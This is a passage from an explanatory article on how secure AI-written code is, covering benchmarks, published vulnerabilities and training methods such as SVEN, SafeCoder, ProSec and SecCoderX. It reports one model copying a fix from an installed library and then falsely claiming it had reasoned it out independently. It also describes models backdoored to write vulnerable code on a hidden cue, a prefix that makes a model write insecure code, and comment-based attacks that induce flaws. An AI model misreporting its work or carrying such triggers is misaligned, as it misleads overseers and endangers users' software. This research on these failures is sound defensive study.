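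Some of the improvement may also come from memory. Endor Labs, another software security company, runs its own SusVibes leaderboard. Its staff looked closely at the winning solutions and found that some agents had copied long comments word for word from the real fix, including public vulnerability ID numbers that did not appear in the task (Compagna, 2026, *Recall, not reasoning*). They also found that Claude Opus 4.8 had copied one answer from an installed copy of the finished library in the project folder. It then described the copy as confirming an implementation it had "reasoned out independently", although its log contained no earlier draft.

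Endor Labs confirmed 182 such cases across its leaderboard, of which 137 were fixes recalled from training. It also corrected some scoring errors, including one in which a solution counted as secure despite failing the task's only security test. After these changes, the secure-and-correct rate of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Cursor, scored 24.0%, which is the bottom of Kabanov's range. Different agent programs and versions of the task set may explain part of the difference.

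Compagna points out that human developers also rely on what they have seen before, so recall isn't wrong in ordinary work. But it is of little use for a guarantee, because a model can only recall a fix for a flaw that somebody has already found.

Kabanov also reran CyberSecEval, an older benchmark that checks short snippets for security alone. The benchmark's 2023 results covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rerun allows a comparison across generations. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the overall finding that security has not kept pace with coding ability. CyberSecEval can support only the security half of that finding, because it does not measure whether code works. According to Express Computer, about half of the security issues the study flagged were false positives. If most of those came from the snippet test, a small change in its scores between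 generations would be weak evidence that security had changed.

### Reminders, reasoning, threat lists and reviews

Kabanov tried several ways to get more secure code out of the same models. Checkmarx gives these effects on SusVibes:

| What the agent had to do | Effect |
|---|---|
| Follow a one-line reminder about security best practice | 1–8 points more secure |
| Reason at maximum effort (a spot check) | No gain in security, and half as many working patches |
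| Draw up a list of threats before coding | 43–49% secure and working |
| Draw up the list, then review the finished code for security | 47–56% secure and working |

The threat list made by far the largest difference. The review added less, raising the bottom of the range by 4 points and the top by 7. Even with both, about half the tasks ended without a secure, working solution. Checkmarx reports that the full procedure uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as coding alone, while Express Computer and Lagonsin both report four to five times the computing cost. The figures may differ because token counts and computing costs are different measures.

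The result for reasoning is surprising because reasoning helped modestly in some of the tests on short tasks. But this result comes from a spot check, and a setting that breaks half of the working patches may be a bad fit for the agent program.

When Kabanov audited failures, he found cases where the agent had named the exact defence in its threat list but still wrote the vulnerable code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In separate experiments, the researchers read agents' logs by hand and found that agents often acknowledged a risk but failed to act on it. They conclude that an agent needs a check that enforces the security requirement before it can finish the task.

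The same experiments show why no single prompt fixes this. Asking for production-ready code cut the failure rate from 24.2% to 6.1% when the user had left out a security rule, but raised it from 8.3% to 25.0% when the user's instructions were insecure. A general request for quality can lead an agent to add protections the user forgot, but it may not stop the agent from following an insecure instruction.

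*SecureVibe* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes, in the same agent program, and labelled each point at which the agent planned, wrote or tested a defence. Writing a defence correlated most strongly with passing the security tests, at 0.47, followed by planning at 0.29 and testing at 0.20. None of these correlations is strong, and they can't show that more planning would help. But their order fits Kabanov's audit, since an agent can plan a defence and never write it.

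### Whole applications

BaxBench, another benchmark, covers the server side of complete web applications rather than single features. Zhao and colleagues describe its tasks as combining coding scenarios with popular web frameworks in several programming languages. The benchmark runs functional tests on each result, then attacks it with exploits designed by security experts. It covers 13 types of weakness.

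Theori scanned 28 agent-built applications without a fixed list of flaws to look for. The full report on the scan, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, lists Xint, Theori's testing product, as its publisher. Twenty-seven of the applications were small and new, either URL shorteners built from a careful specification or message boards built from the request "make me a simple board". The other was Gnuboard7, a large content management system that an AI had rewritten from older code to make it more secure.

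The 434 findings split unevenly. The 27 small applications had 196 between them, and Gnuboard7 alone had 238:

| Type of flaw | 27 small applications | Gnuboard7 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 | 22 |
| Missing or wrong permission checks | 22 | 66 |
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | 3 | 41 |
| Weak credentials and exposed secrets | 18 | 0 |
| All findings, including other types | 196 | 238 |

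Injection was rare in the small applications but accounted for 17% of the findings in Gnuboard7, the large application. Problems with permission checks made up 11% of findings in the small applications and 28% in Gnuboard7. The models' code usually stopped one user from editing another user's post, but in a large application a user who managed one board could sometimes edit another board.

Exposed secrets were less common but more serious, making up 11 of the 23 critical findings in the small applications. A typical case is a default signing key that the model copied from the sort of quick-start example common in its training data. Anyone who knows the default can forge a login. The application runs just as well with the default key as with a secret one, so a functional test won't catch the flaw.

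The counts should be read with caution. Xint claims in one place to have proved that all 434 flaws are exploitable, but in another it calls them "not exploit-proven" and explains that nobody ran them as live attacks. Many of the resource flaws would matter only once the application held a lot of data. Gnuboard7 is also a single application, and Theori had no comparable human-written software, so nobody can tell how many of its flaws came from the rewrite rather than the older code.

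### Why both pictures can be right

SusVibes suggests that agents write vulnerable code most of the time, while Theori found that they avoid the best-known flaws almost entirely in new applications. The results differ mainly because the studies chose their cases differently. Every SusVibes task is a feature whose natural solution has a flaw. Checkmarx acknowledges this and expects a lower rate for everyday code. Theori's small applications contained whatever features a URL shortener or a message board needs, and most of those have a well-known safe solution. An agent building a new application can also choose a database library that makes it hard to introduce SQL injection by accident.

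In an existing project, someone else has made those choices. The Django function's safety depends on how the login process, whose code is elsewhere, handles a username that doesn't exist. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, similarly explains in Help Net Security that the well-documented flaws models now avoid are also simple enough to see and fix in a single line, while the flaws that remain require an understanding of the whole system.

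Size matters even if an agent gets nearly every decision right. Suppose that an application has 300 addresses at which it accepts requests, each of which needs a permission check, and that an agent writes each check correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expected number of gaps is three, and the chance of having none is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. With ten addresses the chance of having none would be about 90%. (The 99% is invented, but the same effect would appear at any error rate above zero.)

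Agents also appear to introduce security flaws, including injection, in changes they submit to real projects. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests written by AI, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The static analyser Semgrep flagged at least one new issue in 104 of them (15.4%). The most common was a search pattern that an attacker can make extremely slow, a form of resource exhaustion. Command injection, SQL injection and path traversal also appeared often. Semgrep alerts are not confirmed vulnerabilities.

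### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced into real software. Its latest total, covering May 2025 to 24 March 2026, is 78, of which 43 rank as critical or high in severity. *Vibe Coding*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama, still cited the total as 78 after mid-July 2026.

The radar starts from a public security advisory and looks for the change that fixed the problem. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains that the radar then searches the project's history for the earlier change that introduced the faulty code, and checks that change for an AI tool's signature, such as the tool's name listed as a co-author. Finally, a language model judges whether the AI-written code caused the vulnerability.

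Several recent entries resemble Theori's findings. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, identified approved senders in one chat service by their display names, so an attacker could get in by choosing an approved name. Another part of the same program let everyone in if the list of approved users was empty. A PDF tool filled its memory when it opened a small file that expanded to an enormous size. But one critical entry, in a tool called Anchorr, is plain cross-site scripting that let any ordinary Discord user steal all the stored secrets.

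These cases count against an unconditional guarantee because they are flaws in released software, not in test programs. They are a poor basis for estimating how common such flaws are. The radar had scanned 46,831 advisories but could assess only the 24% that came with a fix it could trace. It also misses AI-written code without a signature, such as code that a developer pasted from a chat window or committed after removing the tool's name.

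Changes can also be wrongly attributed to agents. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for AI agents' involvement in vulnerability fixes, warns that authors fill in this information themselves and that a tool's name can match a person's. A signature shows that an agent took part in a change, but not how much of it a person wrote or asked for.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 new cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could reflect worse code, greater use of agents or more thorough searching. Five of the ten most recent entries concern OpenClaw, so a single project can greatly affect the total.

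As Panorama notes, the radar does not show that AI tools produce more vulnerabilities than human programmers. The magazine describes an experiment that comes closer to comparing the two, in which 44 professionals did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot improved some aspects of their code's functionality but did not significantly improve how securely they used programming interfaces, and many of the professionals did not notice that their solutions were still insecure.

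## Training models to write secure code

Training can make a model more likely to write secure code even when nobody mentions security. Reminders, threat lists and reviews work only if somebody adds them, and simply asking for secure code often achieves little. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave five general-purpose models 50 coding requests, with and without an instruction to apply security best practices. The instruction lowered the mean share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory allocation flaws hardly changed.

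Since 2023, researchers have trained models to write secure code using learned prefixes, instruction tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Each method raised the security scores that its inventors measured. Later tests that used more scanners and checked whether the code works found much smaller gains and some large losses.

### Training against harmful requests

Developers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for ransomware. A model that refuses all such requests can still answer a harmless one, such as a request for a login page, with code that an attacker can exploit. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, observe that developers had used ordinary tuning to make models' prose less toxic but had paid little attention to the security of their code.

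The closest evidence on how general tuning affects code security comes from He et al., who compared six open base models, which had only been through pretraining, with versions tuned to follow instructions. The models had 1 to 7 billion parameters. Tuning without any security data raised the share of secure programs in all six by 3 to 10 percentage points, but the highest share was still only 70%. The tuning data consisted of coding exercises or real conversations with stronger models, so the improvement may simply come from imitating better programmers.

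*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) compared base and tuned models under an attack that uses comments in the surrounding code to induce insecure code. Tuning slightly lowered the attack's success rate in all three pairs of models: from 87.7% to 85.0% for DeepSeek-Coder, from 88.4% to 84.7% for Qwen2.5, and from 92.3% to 84.1% for Granite-4.0-H-Micro.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of training against harmful requests, since instruction tuning teaches many things at once. Instruction tuning also doesn't reliably improve security. In the rerun of the 2021 Copilot scenarios, it greatly improved the security of code from CodeGemma and StarCoder-2 but reduced it for the largest Code Llama.

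### SVEN's learned prefixes

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, introduced SVEN, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds a prefix, a short sequence of vectors that the model uses as if it had computed them from earlier text. A prefix works somewhat like an instruction at the start of a prompt, except that training can adjust its numbers directly and they don't have to correspond to words. SVEN has one prefix for secure code and one for vulnerable code, and they add only about 0.1% to the model's parameters.

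The training data consists of 803 pairs, each containing a function before and after a security fix. They cover nine types of weakness in Python, C and C++. He and Vechev checked the pairs by hand because the existing collections contained many errors. One supposed fix for path traversal only renamed a directory, and had been collected because its description included the words "path" and "fix". Training on a dataset with about 19 times as many pairs that had not been checked this way gave worse results.

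One pair closely resembles the welcome function from the first section. The original Python function puts stored content into a web page, and the fix adds a call that escapes the content first. Only that call affects security, so SVEN treats changed and unchanged code differently. Let $m_t$ be 1 if token $y_t$ is in the changed part of a program and 0 otherwise. Let $P_c(y_t)$ be the probability of that token, given everything before it, when the model uses prefix $c$. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

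$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P_c(y_t)$$

$$L_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{P_c(y_t)}{P_c(y_t) + P_{\neg c}(y_t)}$$

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t (1 - m_t)\, \text{KL}\big(P_c \,\|\, P_{\text{old}}\big)$$

The first loss makes each prefix more likely to produce its own kind of code, so the model becomes more likely to add the escaping call when given the secure prefix. The second increases the contrast with the opposite prefix $\neg c$, so the model becomes more likely to omit the call when given the vulnerable prefix. The third applies only to unchanged code, and penalises drift from the original model's token probabilities so that the model can still write working programs.

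For CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%. The vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev report that the model's scores on a standard test of whether generated code works stayed close to its original scores.

### SafeCoder's instruction tuning

Jingxuan He and colleagues followed SVEN with SafeCoder, which changes the model's weights and includes security in ordinary instruction tuning. They started with 145 million code changes on GitHub. Filtering by keyword and size of edit left about 150,000, of which CodeQL could analyse 25,000. They counted a change as a security fix if CodeQL found a flaw before it and none after, and 1,211 passed this test. Balancing and cleaning left 465 pairs in six languages. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a request that described what both versions do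 without mentioning security. Adding SVEN's pairs brought the set to 1,268 examples covering 25 types of weakness.

One of the pairs generates an encryption key for RSA, a widely used encryption system. The secure version asks for 2,048 bits and the vulnerable version for 1,024, which is too short. On these pairs, SafeCoder trains only on the tokens that differ. It raises the probability of the secure tokens with the same kind of loss as $L_{\text{LM}}$, and lowers that of the vulnerable ones with an "unlikelihood" loss:

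$$L_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t \log\big(1 - P(y_t)\big)$$

The token "1024" adds about 1.2 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 70%, and about 0.1 if the probability is 10%. Without this loss term, the share of generated code that was secure was 5 points lower for StarCoder-1B and 12 points lower for Phi-2. Training alternates at random between security pairs and ordinary instruction data, so the model continues to be trained on other tasks. There is 5 to 12 times as much instruction data as security data.

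| Secure programs | Base model | Ordinary tuning | Tuning with SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% |

These gains are large, but they were measured on 60 scenarios that cover the same types of weakness as the training data. On types that SafeCoder had not trained on, the share of secure code fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B, stayed within about a point for CodeLlama and Phi-2, and rose from 57.7% to 67.4% for Mistral. Most of the models had apparently learned specific fixes rather than a general ability to write secure code. He and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCoder generalises weakly and offers no formal guarantee.

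The obvious response is to use more varied training data, which *Secure-Instruct* (2025) generates automatically with language models. For 29 of 44 types of weakness, CodeLlama-7B tuned on this data produced secure code at least as often as both the base model and the version tuned with SafeCoder. For the other 15 types, one of those two did better.

### Preference pairs and ProSec

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. The best-known version is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from the paper by Rafailov and colleagues. It follows from the rule in the first section that the odds between two outputs change by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where "gap" is the difference in their rewards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the gap in terms of the old and new probabilities, so a developer does not need a separate reward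 model.

DPO also assumes that the chance of someone preferring output $a$ to output $b$ is $\sigma(\text{gap})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

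Here $y_w$ is the fixed program, $y_l$ is the vulnerable one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. At the start of training both fractions are 1, so the two programs score equally. The loss falls as the fixed program gains probability relative to the vulnerable one.

The word "relative" is important. Suppose that both programs start with a probability of 10%, and that training takes the fixed one to 8% and the vulnerable one to 1%. The difference between the two logarithms is then $\log 0.8 - \log 0.1$, or about 2.1, so the loss has gone down even though the fixed program is now less likely. The missing 11 points have gone to programs outside the pair, and the loss contains no information about whether those are secure. (Whole programs have far smaller probabilities than this, but the arithmetic is the same.)

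Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, applied preference optimisation to secure code. Real fixes are scarce, so they made their own pairs in four steps:

1. A general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, combines ordinary coding requests with types of weakness to write requests that are likely to draw out a particular flaw.
2. The model in training answers each request several times, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable answers.
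3. The same model fixes each vulnerable answer after being told what the flaw is.
4. The analyser checks the fixes, and those that pass become the preferred halves of the pairs.

The third step works because a model can often repair a flaw that someone has pointed out, even if it wrote the flaw itself. By default ProSec uses a variant of DPO called SimPO:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log P(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log P(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

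SimPO drops the comparison with the old model and requires the fixed program to score higher than the insecure one by a margin $\gamma$. It also divides each program's log-probability by its length, $|y|$. Without this division, a fix that adds a few lines would start at a disadvantage, because every extra token makes a program less probable.

Training only on security pairs would teach the model to add defences where they don't belong, such as escaping text for a web page in a program that only prints to a terminal. ProSec therefore includes a second set of pairs with ordinary requests, in which the ordinary program is preferred to the one with the security fix.

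Xu and colleagues report that their training reduced the share of vulnerable code from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. General coding scores rose slightly. When they trained the same two models on SafeCoder's pairs instead, the shares fell only to 44.7% and 40.3%.

One of the paper's experiments varied the amount of ordinary data used in training. With 10% of that data, only 5.9% of the code was vulnerable, but the model's score for working code fell to 15%. With 70%, 25.6% of the code was vulnerable and the score was 45%. Judging the models only on security would therefore favor the one that was much worse at writing working code.

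The ProSec paper also tested Phi-3-mini without the security training, having it revise its code until the analyser found nothing, up to a limit. With at most five revisions, 26.3% of its code remained vulnerable, about the same as the 25.0% with ProSec on the same subset of tests. With at most ten, the figure was 19.4%. Checking and revising each program was therefore about as effective as training, or more so, but slower.

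### Reinforcement learning with a detector

ProSec's preference optimisation uses pairs that are fixed before training begins. In online reinforcement learning, the model instead keeps writing new programs during training, and a reward function scores each one. The training method compares several programs written for the same request and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) present their method, SecCoderX, in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to detect vulnerabilities and provide the reward, rather than use static analysers, which are slow, cover a limited range of flaws and often need code that compiles. The detector receives a program and the type of weakness that the coding request was designed to provoke, reasons about the code,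 and gives a verdict. To create about 24,000 such requests, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what kind of project might contain a known vulnerable snippet, and then what task might lead a programmer to write it.

Writing unit tests for 24,000 tasks would have cost too much, so the reward uses similarity to the model's earlier code as a rough substitute for function:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\, (1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

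The format reward $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for code in the right kind of block. The vulnerability reward $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the detector classifies the code as secure and 0 otherwise. The length reward $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for a program between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the one the model wrote before training, −0.5 for a somewhat shorter program, and −2 for any other length. The last term, $r_{\text{ast}}$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two programs are in structure.

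A program of normal length that passes the detector and has a structural similarity of 0.8 scores $1 + 2 + 1 + 2 \times 1 \times 1.8 = 7.6$. A similar program that fails the detector scores 2. An empty block of code passes the detector, since it has no flaws, but scores $1 + 2 - 2 + 2 \times (-2) \times 1 = -3$, so the formula handles the always-refusing model from the first section quite well. However, scoring doesn't involve running the code, so a broken program can earn a high score if it resembles a broken original.

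Wu and colleagues tested three open models on two benchmarks. On average, the share of answers without a detected flaw rose by 5 to 8 percentage points after training, to between 49% and 55%. The detector's reward caused much of this increase. When they trained one model without it, the model's security score was 6 points lower and its functionality score was 3 points higher.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning but assigns rewards to individual tokens, so that training can focus on the parts of a program that matter for security.

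### Flaws that the detector misses

On four test sets, SecCoderX's detector caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, and 59% of its alarms were correct. Missed flaws and false alarms both affect training, but missed flaws are more serious for a guarantee because training doesn't discourage them and can even make them more common.

The rule from the first section shows why. Suppose that before training a model writes safe code 60% of the time, code with a flaw the detector catches 32% of the time, and code with a flaw it misses 8% of the time. The detector thus catches 80% of the flaws. Suppose also that anything it passes gets a reward $5\beta$ higher than anything it rejects, so the odds move by a factor of about 148:

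| | Before | Weight after the reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe code | 60% | 60 | 88.0% |
| Flaw that the detector catches | 32% | 32 / 148 = 0.2 | 0.3% |
| Flaw that the detector misses | 8% | 8 | 11.7% |

The total share of insecure code falls from 40% to 12%, but the flaws that the detector misses become more common because they gain some of the probability lost by the flaws it catches. The detector flags only 0.3% of the code as insecure.

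A larger reward wouldn't help much. If $u$ is the insecure share before training and $\rho$ is the share of flaws that the detector catches, then even an infinitely large reward leaves an insecure share of

$$\frac{u(1-\rho)}{1-u\rho}$$

which is 11.8% here. The calculation assumes that the detector misses the same patterns every time. If it missed flaws at random, each pattern would still lose some reward on average, and training would make all of them rarer.

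False alarms also do damage, because they train the model to avoid safe code. If the detector wrongly rejects a safe way to query a database, for example, a program that leaves out the query may score better.

SafeCoder has a similar limitation in the data that He and colleagues collected from GitHub. They used CodeQL both to select the fixes for this data and to evaluate the finished models. If CodeQL has no rule for a flaw, this part of the data could not include a fix for that flaw, and the evaluation could not penalize a program for having it.

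### Re-tests with several scanners and unit tests

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), an updated version of the scanner comparison from the first section, tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that involve no training, CodeGuard+ and PromSec. CodeGuard+ restricts how the model chooses tokens, and PromSec rewrites the prompt. PromSec scans the generated code for flaws, has a separate neural network repair them, and has the language model write a better prompt from the repaired code. It repeats these steps until the scanner finds no flaws.

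Researchers developing such methods had usually tested security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. Dai and colleagues tested both on the same programs, using two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each, and checked security with three static analysers instead of only CodeQL.

CodeQL passed nearly all the code, even code from models without any security method, so it could hardly have detected an improvement. Bandit and Bearer passed far fewer programs, as in the first section's comparison. Dai and colleagues examined 44 programs by hand and found that each static analyser missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. Two large language models used as detectors raised false alarms in nearly half of the sample. One reported that a program leaked secrets through its log, but the program didn't write a log.

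Dai and colleagues then looked at programs that had worked before a security method was applied and had stopped working afterwards, while the scanners found no flaws in the new version. In a set of such cases from DeepSeek-Coder, the usual reason was that the method had made the model leave out the risky code:

| Method | Cases | Code removed |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |
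| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |

Some of the other outputs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated. The methods also made an average of 4% of secure programs insecure on one set of tasks and 7% on the other.

PromSec lowered GPT-3.5's secure-and-correct rate from 32% to 24% on the first set of tasks, even though PromSec's original evaluation used that model. It made no significant difference for GPT-4o. On the second set, almost no method improved the rate for any model, but that result deserves less weight. Even GPT-4o solved under 9% of those tasks, and a language model had written the unit tests, so they may have rejected some correct solutions.

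### Changes of wording

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested whether SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec still work when the prompt changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite the comments around each task. In one version, it turned a comment into an informal question a student might ask. In another, it reversed the advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation".

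| Secure programs, by the method's own test | Original prompt | Student's question | Reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN (CodeGen, 2.7B) | 93.7% | about 9 points lower | about 13 points lower |
| SafeCoder (CodeLlama-7B) | 89.0% | 86.3% | 80.6% |
| PromSec (GPT-3.5) | 88% | 90% | 95% |

The student's question is the fairer test, since a model that disables validation after reading "disable input validation" is arguably doing what it was told. On that test, changing how a comment was phrased still more than doubled SVEN's share of insecure programs, from about 6% to about 15%.

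PromSec's score rose with every change that Tessa and colleagues tried, including the addition of useless code, which took it to 98%. They suggest that harder prompts trigger more rounds of repair. But PromSec's scanner does not check whether the code works, so they ran all three methods on tasks from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark with unit tests for both function and security:

| Share of expected outputs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
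|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure and working in unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Secure and working, with reversed advice | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Not working | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Not working, with reversed advice | 38.4% | 41.2% | 70.8% |

With reversed advice, only 3% of PromSec's programs were both secure and working, so its apparent robustness disappeared. CodeQL passed 99.4% of the programs, but 71% did not work.

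At least one set of figures from Tessa and colleagues must be wrong. Their "consensus" rate counts only programs that pass the unit tests and satisfy every scanner, so it should be lower than the rate for unit tests alone, but it is higher for all three methods (10.2% against 3.0% for SafeCoder, for example). The models were also small and old, and the settings for SVEN and SafeCoder limited each program to 300 or 256 tokens, which may have cut some short. The tables leave out the untuned models, so they show that performance was bad but not whether the methods made the models worse.

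### SecCoderX's answer to the lost functionality

Wu and colleagues did compare tuned models with untuned ones. They used the Effective Safety Rate, which is like the secure-and-correct rate but gives partial credit for code that partly works. A program with a detected flaw scores zero, and any other program scores the fraction of its function that works. Averaged over two benchmarks, the results were:

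| Effective Safety Rate | Untuned | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 13.1% | 19.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 35.8% |

ProSec and SafeCoder made every model worse by this measure. CodeLlama solved 26% of problems at the first attempt on a general coding test both before and after tuning with ProSec, but its score for function on the security-sensitive tasks in CyberSecEval fell from 36% to 14%. The ProSec paper measured function on general tasks, where performance had changed little, which could explain how the decline was missed.

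Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they had to train at least one of the ProSec models themselves. The harm also varies between tests. Dai and colleagues found no significant change in the secure-and-correct rate when they applied SafeCoder to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but the model's score fell by more than a third in Wu's test. SafeCoder's inventors never tuned that model, so the difference may come from the training runs as well as the tasks.

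SecCoderX did better than the untuned models in all three cases, by 2.0 to 3.5 points. The paper's figure of about 10% is the relative improvement.

The two benchmarks also don't support the gain equally. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how well each program did its job, and the models gained 3 to 5 points. CWEval runs the programs, and there the results were mixed:

| Effective Safety Rate on CWEval | Untuned | SecCoderX | Change |
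|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0% | 18.1% | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.4% | 34.3% | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.9% | 34.3% | +1.4 |

CWEval has only 119 tasks, and Wu and colleagues scored one answer to each, so a gain of 1.4 points amounts to fewer than two tasks. The score for function alone fell by 3 to 4 points for both Qwen models. The drop was much smaller than with the earlier methods, but it doesn't fit the claim that SecCoderX improves security without compromising function.

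SecCoderX therefore seems to avoid most of the damage that ProSec and SafeCoder did in the same tests. The evidence that it more often produces code that is both secure and working is weaker, and comes mostly from a language model's judgement. Even the best of the three models scored under 36%.

### Models trained to write insecure code

The same training methods can make a model less secure, as SVEN's vulnerable prefix does. He and Vechev warn that someone could build such a prefix into an open model and redistribute the model. Users might not notice, because the programs it generates would still work.

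A model that writes insecure code only in certain circumstances is a more troubling case. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models to write secure code normally and vulnerable code when the prompt contained a particular cue. The models still did this after standard safety training. A developer who receives such a model therefore cannot count on ordinary safety training to remove the behavior, though the experiment does not show that models develop it on their own.

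Later work has shown that training can also weaken security unintentionally. *SoK* found that further training versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on text unrelated to code made them write more vulnerabilities, though their programs worked at least as well as before. Toxic text raised the number of vulnerabilities by 34%, more than twice the increase from harmless text. A company that tunes a secure model on its customer service records would therefore need to test the model's code again.

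Other researchers are looking for ways to stop models from learning unwanted traits during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trains models on deliberately insecure code to study a defence in which explicitly prompting for an unwanted trait during training can suppress it when the model is in use. This could help developers who suspect that their training data is bad, but it is less useful to someone who downloads a model that has already been trained.

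Testing offers little protection against a model that writes insecure code only when a particular cue appears in the request, unless the tester knows the cue. If the cue appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests, a tester who draws 1,000 requests at random has only about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker who knows the cue can put it in every request.

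## Hazard analysis of a coding model as a controller

Training can make a model more likely to write secure code, but it cannot supply facts about the system where the code will run. For example, whether the welcome function from the first section is exploitable depends on where the name comes from, and the model may have no way to find out. How much of the problem training could solve depends on what leads a model to write each piece of insecure code. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is a systematic way to look for these causes.

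### The four steps of STPA

Older methods of hazard analysis identify components that could fail and combine the probabilities of those failures. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, argue that these methods miss accidents in which every component does what its designers specified. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Similarly, the welcome function and its caller can each work as intended but together let an attacker run a script.

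An STPA analyst starts by listing losses and hazards. A loss is any harm that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. For a website, a loss might be an attacker taking over a user's account, and a hazard might be the site sending out pages in which a stranger's text can run as a script. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the site must never send out such pages. In this scheme, a model writing insecure code is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, because a hazard describes the whole system.

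The next step is to draw the control structure. Controllers send control actions to the processes below them and receive feedback from them. Each controller has a control algorithm, which uses its process model to select actions. Leveson and Thomas call the contents of the process model "beliefs", even when the controller is a simple machine. For example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller has a belief about whether the aircraft has landed.

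The analyst then goes through every control action and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- The controller does not provide the action when the system needs it.
- It provides the action when doing so causes a hazard.
- It provides the action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the action too soon or continues it for too long.

Every unsafe control action on the list must include its context, because an action such as braking is unsafe only in some situations, such as during a normal takeoff. The context must describe the actual state of the world, not what the controller believes, because the last step of the analysis covers false beliefs.

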